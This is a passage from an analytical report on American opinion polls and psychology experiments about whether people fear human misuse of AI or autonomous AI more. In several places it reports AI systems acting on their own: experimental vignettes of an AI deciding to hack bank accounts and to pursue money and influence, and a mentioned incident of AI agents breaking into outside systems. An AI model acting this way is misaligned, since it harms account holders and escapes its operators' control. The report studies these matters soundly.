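Reports on these surveys often merge three attitudes toward a group: expecting it to attack others with AI, believing it will put its own interests ahead of the public's, and believing it means well but can't do the job. People who expect an attack and people who think a regulator doesn't understand the technology might both say that they don't trust the people in charge of AI, but only the former fear human misuse.

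Competence also matters in opposite ways for enemies and protectors. An incompetent terrorist is reassuring, while an incompetent AI company is alarming.

Distrust of AI companies is especially hard to interpret because people can give the same survey answer for different reasons. Suppose three people tell a pollster that they have no trust in a company. One expects it to manipulate voters with its chatbot, which would be misuse. Another expects it to skip safety tests to beat a competitor, which would be carelessness. The third fears loss of control, because they think nobody, however careful, knows how to control such powerful systems.

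Better questions can separate views about motive from views about competence. In October 2025, a survey of 2,519 American adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) measured whether people trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind, which concerns only motive. A matching question about competence might be whether AI companies could keep control of their systems if they tried.

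### How much people fear these groups anyway

Many people feared criminals, terrorists and hostile states long before they had heard of ChatGPT. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year how afraid they are of a long list of things. The table shows the share who were afraid or very afraid of some items that involve a human culprit, none of which mentions AI. The 2025 figures come from Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025). The 2026 figures come from the Japanese news blog Karapaia's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026), which lists only the top ten fears.

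| Fear | Culprit | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | Own government | 69.1% | 61.1% |
| Russia using nuclear weapons | Hostile state | 53.7% | Not in top ten |
| Government tracking of personal data | Own government | 52.7% | 48.9% |
| Corporate tracking of personal data | Companies | 50.7% | Not in top ten |
| Identity theft | Criminals | 50.7% | Not in top ten |
| Terrorist attack | Terrorists | 49.9% | 47.3% |

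Apart from corrupt officials, the 2025 figures all lie within four points of each other, so no other group stands out. They also show how common these fears are without any mention of AI. If a poll found that half of Americans feared a terrorist attack planned with AI, that might only reflect the usual fear of terrorists. To measure what AI adds, a pollster could ask half the sample about a terrorist attack and the other half about one planned with AI.

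In 2026, two fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time. AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of cyberterrorism, according to Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026). Neither item specifies who would do the harm, so someone who fears for the political process could be thinking of a candidate who fakes videos, a foreign propaganda agency or the companies that own the chatbots.

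The ranking can depend on very small differences. AI ranked above the serious illness of a loved one by 51.9% to 51.8%, a result that Tangermann (2026) emphasizes in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer*. With 1,221 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of nearly 3 points. A fear can also rise in the ranking when fewer people report it. Terrorist attacks moved from 15th place to 10th while the share who feared them fell, because other fears, such as cyberterrorism, fell further.

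### Criminals and fraudsters

Fraud is the kind of misuse people are most likely to encounter themselves. The polling firm JL Partners surveyed more than 3,000 Americans between December 2025 and February 2026, and 37% put AI-enabled fraud among their top three concerns about AI. No other concern scored higher, and only 18% chose politically biased AI. These figures come secondhand from a blog post, *America's AI Fears Exposed* (2026), so some caution is warranted. The 37% also excludes people who worry about fraud but worry more about at least three other things.

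In six online focus groups in August 2025, participants from both parties described online scams as an urgent national security problem, according to the advocacy group National Security Action's *Voters Increasingly View Technology and Cybersecurity as Pressing National Security Issues* (2025). Focus groups can't show how common a view is, and everyone in these groups followed foreign policy at least occasionally.

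The German survey published in 2024 had a similar result, with misuse by criminals receiving the highest risk score of its 71 statements. But "criminals" could mean a teenager with a voice-cloning app or a gang that shuts down hospitals for ransom. None of these surveys asked separately about small frauds and large criminal attacks.

### Terrorists

One study asked voters and experts about terrorists with AI weapons. Most of the other evidence is indirect, because pollsters tend to ask about terrorism and AI as separate worries or to mention terrorists' likely weapons in a question about policy.

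Fox News (2026) took the first approach in a March poll of voters. It found that 73% were extremely or very concerned about attacks by Islamic terrorists, 70% about attacks by other terrorists and 66% about AI. So at least 39% were highly concerned about both AI and Islamic terrorism, but they may not have connected the two. A voter could fear terrorist attacks and, separately, fear losing their job to AI.

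Demand Progress is a campaign group that favours stricter regulation of technology companies. Its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (September 2025) asked 2,000 adults whether AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The question didn't specify who would use AI this way, so people who answered yes may have been thinking of terrorists, governments or ordinary blackmailers. It also combined weapons that could kill many people with blackmail, a much smaller crime, so respondents could have said yes with only one of them in mind.

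The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, has polled on these weapons repeatedly, but its questions measure support for policies and mention terrorists mainly as a reason to act. In January 2025, it asked whether Congress should ban exports of powerful AI models to China and other potential adversaries (AI Policy Institute, 2025). One argument it gave in favour was that terrorists could use American models to help with cyberattacks and biological attacks, but someone could support the ban only because of China.

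Another of the institute's questions combines human misuse and autonomous AI. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Asked to choose between no regulation and guardrails to prevent advanced AI "from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", 78% chose guardrails and 8% chose no regulation. A voter who cared about only one of those dangers would still have had good reason to choose guardrails.

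In the same poll, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI systems and that Congress should address it, while 71% supported a bill requiring safety tests, including tests to ensure that "bad actors" couldn't turn the systems into weapons. The institute set out the arguments against the bill but gave none against the statement on loss of control. That difference could easily explain the 13-point gap, so the poll may not show more concern about loss of control than about misuse.

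### Hostile states

The highest figure for any culprit is for foreign governments. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that in 2025, 87% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, including 43% who thought it very likely. The polling company Gallup conducted the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that promotes American competitiveness in AI. The sample was 3,128 adults, interviewed between 25 April and 5 May, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

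The threshold for saying yes was low. An attack by any foreign government at any time in two decades would count, and a single cyberattack on a government agency might be enough. The question also measured whether people expected an attack, not how worried they were. In the same survey, 41% thought AI would make national security risks worse and 37% thought it would make them better. So at least 46% of adults expected a foreign AI attack without expecting AI to make those risks worse. Some of them may have thought AI would help the United States defend itself at least as much as it helped the attackers.

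In a Morning Consult poll from February 2025, just over three quarters of more than 2,000 registered voters thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the country, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which published the poll and campaigns for AI safeguards. That share is lower than Gallup's 87%, even though the poll's question was broader. "Foreign actors" includes terrorists and criminal gangs as well as governments, and "harm" covers more than "attack". Gallup's 20-year period probably explains part of the gap, and the different samples may explain some of the rest.

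Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. The summary in Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) focuses on trust, training and the economy and gives no new figure for foreign attacks, so it is unclear whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed this expectation.

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked voters which goal mattered more in AI policy, and 71% chose keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. The first option combines two goals, so someone who wanted the United States to dominate the technology could choose it without fearing an attack.

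Fear of foreign governments also affects how people see their own government's weapons. Vigers and Lall report that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. If other countries developed them first, 53% would support developing them and 32% would oppose it. This is the competitive pressure behind the automated war that neither side wanted, and a rival's citizens may reason the same way.

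All these questions concern threats to the United States. People in other countries would have different hostile states in mind, including, in some countries, the United States.

### Companies

Surveys about companies mostly ask about trust. In the 2026 Bentley University-Gallup survey, 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Trust fell further among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

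"Responsibly" covers both motive and competence. A bank is irresponsible if it uses AI to find customers it can overcharge, or if its badly tested AI system accidentally leaks customers' account details. "Businesses" is also broad, and includes supermarkets and insurers as well as the companies that develop AI.

Trust in AI developers also appears to be low. Almost three quarters of adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in late 2025, and 15% trusted AI companies to steer the technology, according to a secondhand report by the cryptocurrency news site Coinlive. Neither question asked why people felt this way.

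In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute told voters that some officials and industry leaders thought AI companies understood the technology best and should lead on safety standards, while others wanted a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Voters preferred government-led standards by 62% to 24%. If people distrusted the companies mainly because they doubted their expertise, the argument that the companies understood AI best should have persuaded them. Perhaps most voters accepted that the companies were knowledgeable but didn't want them to judge their own work. This is weak evidence, since some voters may not have believed the argument, and others may have been swayed by the mention of national security.

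AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026) reports that 68% of 2,830 likely voters supported holding AI companies legally responsible when people use their models to cause serious harm, such as creating biological weapons, attacking critical infrastructure or causing mass casualties. 15% opposed it, even though the question included the objection that this would unfairly punish developers for what bad actors do. The sample came from ten congressional districts, listed in AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), so it doesn't represent the whole country.

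Voters could support this policy without believing that the companies are malicious. They could see the terrorist as the culprit and still want the developer penalized for poor safeguards.

### People's own government

Americans want their government to do more about AI, but many doubt that either party would do it well. In June and July 2026, 68% of 1,320 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% thought it had done too much, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Among Democrats, 80% said "too little", as did 58% of Republicans.

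In October, ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026) asked which party people trusted to do a better job on 13 issues. On AI, 26% chose the Democrats, 19% the Republicans and 6% both equally, while 49% trusted neither. That was the highest "neither" figure for any issue, eight points above the figure for reducing corruption in government. About 1,270 adults answered the AI question, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. The phrase "a better job" suggests competence, but people who think the AI industry has bought both parties would also answer "neither".

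Doubting that politicians can manage AI is different from fearing that they will use it to spy on people, and there is little evidence about that fear. Chapman University asks about government tracking of personal data without mentioning AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 69% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy and data security, but it didn't ask whether the government, a company or a thief would be responsible. Clearer Thinking's study included an item on authoritarian control, but it covered powerful groups anywhere in the world. None of the three asked Americans how likely their own government was to use AI against them.

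### Everyday harms and disasters

Pollsters ask about criminals mainly when the subject is fraud, about foreign governments when it is attacks on the country, and about terrorists, if at all, when it is biological weapons. Because each culprit is paired with a harm of a certain size, we can't conclude from these results that people fear criminals most for small harms and hostile states most for large ones. The results would look much the same if people thought a criminal gang and a foreign army equally likely to black out a city.

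Surveys that vary the size of the harm usually don't specify who would cause it. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in the October poll, 73% of adults saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, but only 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. As in the German survey, fewer people expect the larger harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, though, "AI hacking" could mean hacking by criminals, foreign spies or the AI agents themselves.

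The Clearer Thinking study comes closest to a comparison because the same people rated misuses of very different scale. Scams and authoritarian control ranked next to each other. The comparison leaves out terrorists and mass killing.

None of these surveys asked about all five groups causing harm of the same size, so they can't show whether the group people fear most changes as the harm grows. A pollster could test this by pairing each group with three sizes of harm, such as the loss of one household's savings, a city's power supply or a million lives. If 2,000 people each judged three of the 15 combinations, chosen at random, each combination would get about 400 answers. The margin of error for the difference between two combinations would be about 7 points, small enough to detect any large change in the ranking.

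## Reasons people give, and experiments on blame

Polls usually record which dangers people fear but not why. Open-ended surveys record some of the reasons in people's own words, and psychologists have tested how people divide blame when a human and a machine cause harm together.

### Why people call AI unsafe

Between April and August 2025, the polling company Civiqs asked Americans in what ways they thought AI was unsafe. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) is based on 4,565 typed answers, which staff sorted into 11 categories with the help of AI. They classified each answer by the concern it expressed most strongly, and left out people who seemed unsure or didn't think AI was unsafe.

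Mistakes and false information were the most common concern (21%), followed by malicious use (14%) and a lack of control and regulation (12%). Another 8% mainly mentioned deepfakes and impersonation, and 8% feared that AI would become autonomous, many of whom referred to the film *Terminator*. One person in the malicious-use group wrote that the technology was benign and "it is humans with bad intentions that are the problem".

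If deepfakes count as misuse, 22% mainly feared human misuse and 8% autonomous AI. The other 70% named something else, such as wrong answers, lost jobs or the decline of critical thinking. When a pollster makes people choose between malicious humans and autonomous agents, most of them are probably ranking two dangers they would not have mentioned first. But Civiqs asked about safety in general, not disasters. Someone who got bad advice from a chatbot could reasonably call AI unsafe without expecting a catastrophe.

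Another survey, Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), seems to contradict this ranking. Pew surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025. The 57% who rated AI's risks for society as high explained why, and a single answer could count towards several categories. The most common reason was the loss of human skills and connections (27%), followed by damage to accurate information (18%), concern about people's ability to control AI (17%) and use for nefarious purposes, including crime (11%). Control was six points ahead of misuse, well outside the margin of error of about two points.

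The two surveys agree more than they appear to, because Civiqs split worries about control into two categories, weak regulation and autonomous AI. Together these total 20%, which is also six points more than the 14% for malicious use. Misuse leads only if we count deepfakes as misuse or exclude weak regulation from worries about control.

The ranking depends on what people mean by control. Several answers that Civiqs quotes under this heading complain that companies chase profit or that nobody is watching the programmers. A man in the Pew Research Center survey thought society would be too slow to regulate AI. These people may be blaming companies and governments more than machines.

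### What could go wrong, and who should prevent it

People's answers also depend on the situation they have in mind. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. Each participant read about one everyday use of a fictional chatbot called Waso, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. Half described something that could go wrong. The other half read about a specific failure, such as Waso recommending a cereal that contained nuts, and rated how likely something similar was in real life.

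Among participants asked to think of a failure themselves, 28% mentioned poor-quality output, 27% mentioned made-up information, and very few mentioned malicious use. But those who read about a specific failure tended to rate failures caused by users as more likely than other kinds. Perhaps people rarely think of misuse when they imagine using a chatbot, but find it plausible once someone describes it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that most of their scenarios put the participant in the role of the user, which may have discouraged people from thinking of users as a source of harm.

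"Caused by users" also covered much more than crime. It included a lawyer who filed Waso's text without checking it, and pupils who handed in essays written by Waso. Everyone who read the essay scenario rated it very likely, but that is little evidence of how likely they thought misuse by terrorists was. The sample was also unusual, since 93% of participants used generative AI. None of the scenarios involved an AI agent escaping human control, so the study can't show how likely people thought that was.

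When the researchers asked who should address the potential harms, 49% of participants named governments and regulators, 47% AI companies and 12% users. People could name more than one, and about 30% wanted a shared effort. These answers don't show whom people would blame for the harm, since some participants wanted governments to regulate AI so that other people couldn't use it to steal and scam.

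### Why some people rejected a warning about extinction

In 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 American adults whether they agreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, and why. The statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 who disagreed. One researcher sorted the answers into themes and a second reviewed them. An answer could contain several themes.

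| Theme | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

The two themes closest to the idea that AI is only a tool were human control and lack of capability. People who cited human control wrote that AI would do only what its programmers told it to, or that someone could switch it off. Those who cited lack of capability often said that AI had no consciousness or emotions and so no reason to take over.

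A few answers in the Rethink Priorities study expressed the view that people are the real danger. One participant saw much more danger in governments using AI on their own citizens than in a rogue AI. Another called AI "a tool that can be used for harm". The researchers had no separate theme for this view and counted these answers under others, so we don't know how common it was.

These percentages describe only people who disagreed with the statement. The 8.8% who expected humans to stay in control were about 30 people, and the researchers did not sort the answers of the other 759 participants. Some of them may also have thought of AI as a tool and feared what people would do with it. The sample was unweighted, and Rethink Priorities warns that people may give reasons they thought of only after making up their minds.

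Much of the opposition was to the statement's wording. Many participants objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and some who rejected the idea of extinction still wanted AI to be monitored carefully. Disagreeing with the statement is therefore weak evidence that someone considers humans a greater danger than autonomous AI.

### How people assign blame to machines

Intention matters a great deal when people judge each other. A standard psychological model of blame begins with whether someone caused the harm and whether they meant to. If they didn't mean to, blame depends on whether they had a duty to prevent the harm and were able to.

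Machines complicate judgments of blame because it is unclear whether they can intend anything. Psychologists distinguish two sides of having a mind: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, which includes pain and pleasure. A person might think an AI system could plan a theft without thinking it could feel greedy.

People seem willing to blame an AI system even when they don't see much of a mind in it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to unintended harm. Each person judged two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI system itself. About 36% gave the system some fault in at least one case. How much fault they gave it was only weakly correlated with how much agency (0.12) or experience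 (0.11) they saw in the AI systems they used every day.

One reason may be that "blame" also has a weaker meaning. We can say that a forest fire is to blame for driving families from their homes without thinking the fire deserves punishment. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) use this example in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* to explain why a high blame rating for a machine may not be a moral judgement.

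Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system could not legally bear fault, so they had to divide its share among the other parties. In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the user or the victim rather than the company. Some of this was proportional adjustment, but the figure was still 27% by a stricter measure that allowed for it. A two-way poll question that doesn't list companies may similarly shift the blame people would have put on companies to the two options it does list.

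### Misuse and misalignment in the same story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports the experiments closest to the choice between human misuse and autonomous AI. British and American participants read about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In one version, Brown told the AI to get money by breaking into the accounts. In another, he asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI decided to hack the bank. In a third, he only mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, and the AI began seeking money and influence by itself.

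Between 52 and 56 people read each version and rated how much Brown and the AI were to blame, on separate scales from 0 to 100. A later experiment swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking. About 80 people read each version in that experiment.

| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human ordered the hack, AI carried it out | 87 | 47 |
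| Human asked for money, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 |
| AI ordered the hack, human carried it out | 87 | 57 |
| AI asked for money, human chose to hack | 94 | 25 |

The first row describes misuse and the second describes misalignment. People mostly blamed whoever decided to commit the crime, whether that was the human or the AI. They were not generally reluctant to blame a machine.

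Participants judged machines more leniently for the same behaviour. A human who chose to hack the bank received 94 points, and an AI that did so received 74. When the hacker was following orders, the human received 87 and the AI 47, so the difference doubled from 20 points to 40. Carro and Lagnado's explanation is that people expect a human to be able to refuse an order but see an obedient AI as having little choice.

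In the third row, Brown asked for nothing and still received an average of 49 points. Perhaps people look for a human to blame even when the machine makes every decision. But an average near the middle of the scale can also mean that some people blamed him heavily and others hardly at all.

In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Adding the developer led them to hold the user less responsible but did not reduce the role they gave the AI. The result supports the suspicion that some people who choose "humans" in a poll are thinking of companies.

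### When both the human and the machine make a mistake

Studies of cars show a similar leniency towards machines, but only in some circumstances. In September 2017, Awad and colleagues asked 786 Americans about stories in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The second driver was supposed to correct the main driver's errors, and either driver could be a human or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100, and the researchers combined the two ratings.

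In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. A machine that did this received 84 points and a human 87, almost the same. In others, the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When a human and a machine shared the car in these stories, the human received 73 to 78 points and the machine 53 to 57.

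When both drivers were machines, each received about 68 points. Participants therefore blamed a machine 11 to 15 points less for the same mistake when a human had also made one. They rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so low expectations of machines do not explain the difference. Awad and colleagues did not determine the cause. They found no such difference in a separate experiment in which the drivers had to choose between killing one person and killing five.

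Many plausible AI disasters would involve mistakes by both people and machines. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, AI agents broke into outside systems after their makers had neglected basic security. If people judge such cases as they judged the cars, they will tend to emphasise the human mistake. When a pollster asks them to choose, they may count all such disasters as harm by humans, even though nobody intended harm.

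### Three explanations for the focus on people

In a forced choice, more Americans choose humans than AI, possibly because they see AI as a tool without goals of its own. If so, they should blame the AI more when it makes its own decisions, and people who believe that AI only follows instructions should be especially likely to choose humans. The bank experiments directly support the first prediction. Nobody has tested the second, which would require asking the same people about AI's capacity for goals and about the two dangers.

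This explanation must be incomplete. Participants readily blamed an AI that chose to rob a bank, and most Americans told CBS News in September 2026 that they worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. Many people can evidently make sense of the idea of a harmful autonomous AI, though they may still think it is unlikely or applies only to future systems.

A second explanation is that people consider intended harm worse than unintended harm. If so, a thousand deaths caused by a terrorist using an AI system would seem worse than a thousand caused by a faulty AI system. Outside AI, the evidence for this effect is good. Ames and Fiske (2013), in *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They’re Not*, found across several experiments that people judged identical damage to be greater if someone had caused it on purpose. This held even when people estimated the damage in money, and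 when they had an incentive to be accurate.

Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* describes one of these experiments, in which 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment was either accidental or deliberate. The statistical analysis suggested that people judged the deliberate harm to be more severe because they wanted to blame someone for it. Legal training does not remove this bias. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* reports that judges, attorneys and a comparison group all rated intentional harms as more severe than accidental ones of a similar range.

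According to *Intent to Harm*, a release from the Association for Psychological Science, Ames and Fiske thought policymakers sometimes spend too much on preventing murders and terrorist attacks compared with problems such as malnutrition. The same bias could draw attention towards AI-assisted terrorism and away from accidents. But it would make people worry more about human misuse than autonomous AI only if they thought the AI had no intentions. Someone who imagines an AI plotting against humanity is also imagining intended harm, and may find it just as grave or worse. So this explanation partly depends on the first one.

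In the German ratings, misuse led by much more on likelihood than on risk, which also suggests that severity is not the main difference. A better test would have people rate disasters with the same number of deaths, varying only whether the cause was a terrorist, an AI pursuing its own goal or a technical fault. If people rated the terrorist's attack worst, intention could help explain why they put misuse first.

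The third explanation is that people already know about AI misuse from the news. They have heard of voice-cloning scams and fake videos of politicians, whereas until recently they knew rogue AI mainly from films. If this is right, people who see more reports of misuse should think misuse is more likely, and reports of AI agents breaking into computers should raise concern about autonomous AI.

The support for this is indirect. Li and colleagues suggest that news coverage may explain why people rated user-caused failures as more likely, since these are the most common failures in publicly reported incidents, but they did not measure how much news participants followed. Everyday familiarity would explain the result about pupils' essays equally well. And if news coverage made people think of malicious use, more participants might have mentioned it without prompting.

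Familiarity alone isn't enough to explain this either, because *Terminator* has made autonomous AI familiar to many people. Reports of real events would also have to affect them more than fiction does. That would be reasonable, since many real frauds, unlike a film about killer robots, are good evidence of what will happen in the future.

All three explanations could be partly true. The idea of AI as a tool has the most direct support from experiments about AI, though those experiments measured blame, not fear. The effect of intention is well established for other harms, but researchers still need to test it on AI disasters. The news explanation is plausible but the least tested.

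### Blame and prediction

Blaming someone for a past event is also different from predicting what will cause a future one. Someone who would hold a terrorist fully responsible for an AI-designed pandemic might still think that a misaligned AI is more likely to cause a disaster.

Blame experiments also specify facts that a forecast has to estimate. Carro and Lagnado told their participants that the hack had happened and who had decided on it. The participants who gave the AI 74 points therefore showed how they judged an AI that had chosen to rob a bank, but not how often they expected AI systems to make such choices. The theft cost millions of dollars, but nobody died. People might divide the blame differently after a disaster that killed thousands, particularly if the AI's makers had warned beforehand that it could happen.

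## How question wording changes the answer

Two polls of American adults, taken on almost the same days in the last week of September 2026, gave very different impressions of how many people fear AI acting on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 33% were more concerned about autonomous agents than about humans using AI. In the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Opinion can't have changed that much between the polls, so the questions must account for nearly all of the difference.

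Questions about AI disasters vary in whether AI or a person does the harm, how bad the harm is, whether the question names a culprit, whether respondents must choose between dangers, and what they heard just before the question.

### Experiments and comparisons between polls

The best evidence on wording comes from experiments in which respondents are randomly assigned different versions of a question. If the gap between the answers to two versions is larger than the margin of error, the wording almost certainly caused it. Comparisons of similar questions from separate polls are weaker evidence, because the sample, the date and the earlier questions usually differ too.

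In April 2023, YouGov randomly gave 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some AI development. The plain version got 57% support. The second mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 61% supported the pause. The third added the critics' reply, and support was 60%. About 330 people saw each version, too few to detect a difference smaller than about 7 points, but the results rule out a very large effect.

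Earlier that month, YouGov had asked 20,810 adults the second version, and 69% had supported a pause. Support for the same wording therefore differed by 8 points between the two polls, twice the largest gap between the three versions. The open letter was more recent news during the first poll, and the questions were in a different order. Anyone who compared the 69% with the 57% would have attributed the gap to wording, although most of it had other causes.

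No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to a misuse or an autonomous-AI version of the same question about a future disaster. Carro and Lagnado varied whether a human or an AI decided to rob a bank, but they asked about blame for a past event. A pollster could easily run the missing experiment by asking 1,000 people how worried they are that somebody will use AI to kill a million people, and another 1,000 how worried they are that an AI system will do so on its own. The margin of error for the difference would be about 4 points.

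### Whether AI or a person does the harm

"AI will destroy humanity" suggests a rogue system because AI is the subject, but the phrase could also cover a terrorist using AI. "Humans using AI to harm humanity" makes it clear that people are responsible. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race in the same way as it asked about nuclear weapons, which people would have to launch, so the answers don't show whether Americans expect AI to act on its own.

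The closest randomised test varied the language people read before answering. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited explanatory articles about large language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. One version called recommendation systems "smart engines" that make predictions, while the other called them algorithms that companies use to make predictions. The 718 American participants each read one version and answered questions before and after reading.

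Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by their responsibility for various harms, and said how much they agreed that humans might lose control of AI. The version they had read barely affected their answers to either question. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be with and without an effect. Across both technologies, they found moderate evidence that the version had no effect on blame or on fear of losing control. For language models alone, the evidence about fear of losing control was inconclusive.

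Phrasing by itself may therefore have little influence, at least after one reading. But the two versions of each article described the same facts, whereas changing "terrorists use AI to kill people" to "AI kills people" in a poll may change the event people imagine, which could have a much larger effect.

What people imagine also depends on what they think AI is. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe asked some of their respondents which technologies used it. According to GovAI's *Topline questionnaire*, 64% chose social robots and 53% chose drones without a human controller, but only 36% chose Google Search and 28% chose recommendations from Netflix or Amazon. Many people at the time evidently took "AI" to mean machines that move about by themselves. Mentioning robots did not always change their answers, however. When the researchers randomly varied whether a statement about the need for careful management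 referred to AI, robots or both, 84% agreed about AI, 82% about robots and 82% about both, which are differences within the margin of error.

A definition that stresses AI's independence may affect answers more. Monmouth University described AI to respondents in early 2023 as computers that can "think for themselves", and 9% expected more good than harm from it. A few months later, Rethink Priorities asked a similar question without that description and estimated that 48% expected more good. Rethink Priorities suggested that the description could have made people think of hostile machines. But it also offered more answer options and recruited people through the online platform Prolific, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the description.

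Some questions mix human misuse with AI acting on its own. Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", which implies a human user, but one of its examples was "blackmailing users", which sounds more like something the AI would do itself.

### How bad the harm is

In a September 2026 poll for Politico, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% considered this almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. Landymore's title overstates the result, since people can judge a risk to be moderate without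 being terrified of it.

Other polls have found much lower figures. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, in which 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. But Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* gives a figure of 53%. The table compares these results with those of two surveys from April 2023.

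| Source | What AI would do | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | Destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Android Central | Destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
| YouGov | End the human race | At least somewhat likely | 44% |
| Jain | Cause human extinction | Likely | 27% |
| Rethink Priorities | Cause human extinction within 50 years | At least moderately likely | 22% |
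| Rethink Priorities | Cause human extinction within 10 years | At least moderately likely | 9% |

The two polls also offered different answer options, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that "extinction" sounds less believable than "destroy humanity". Somebody who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity could call that a significant risk and still consider it unlikely. Counting only the Politico respondents who chose "almost certain" or "significant" lowers the figure from 63% to 37%, much closer to Jain's 27%. The remaining gap might come from the wording, from the difference between adults and registered voters, or from the Hugging Face incident, which happened between the two polls.

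In one poll, 53% thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, while in another only 27% thought it was likely to cause extinction. The answer options can't explain this gap, but perhaps "destroy" has a wider meaning. The Americans who told Pew they feared the loss of human skills and connections might say AI was destroying humanity even if everybody survived. This is a guess, because the polls also sampled different groups and nobody seems to have compared the two wordings directly.

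The effect of a time limit is clearer, because Rethink Priorities asked about both 10 and 50 years in the same survey. Extinction seemed at least moderately likely to 9% of respondents within 10 years and to 22% within 50. When a question sets no limit, some people may be thinking of the very distant future.

People also consider losing control of AI more likely than being destroyed by it. Android Central reports that 63% thought AI would probably become too advanced for humans to control, 10 points more than expected it to destroy humanity. So at least 10% expected humans to lose control of AI but not to be destroyed by it. Treating "loss of control" as another name for human extinction would misrepresent their answers.

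Asking how concerned people are, rather than how likely they think a danger is, can even change how they rank dangers. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, more people were concerned about AI ending humanity (46%) than about an asteroid doing so (37%), but people rated the asteroid as the more likely cause. Rethink Priorities pointed out that "concerned" could mean that people thought an outcome was likely, thought it would be terrible, or felt anxious about it. When it asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in their daily lives, 72% said only a little or not at all.

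### Whether people have to choose

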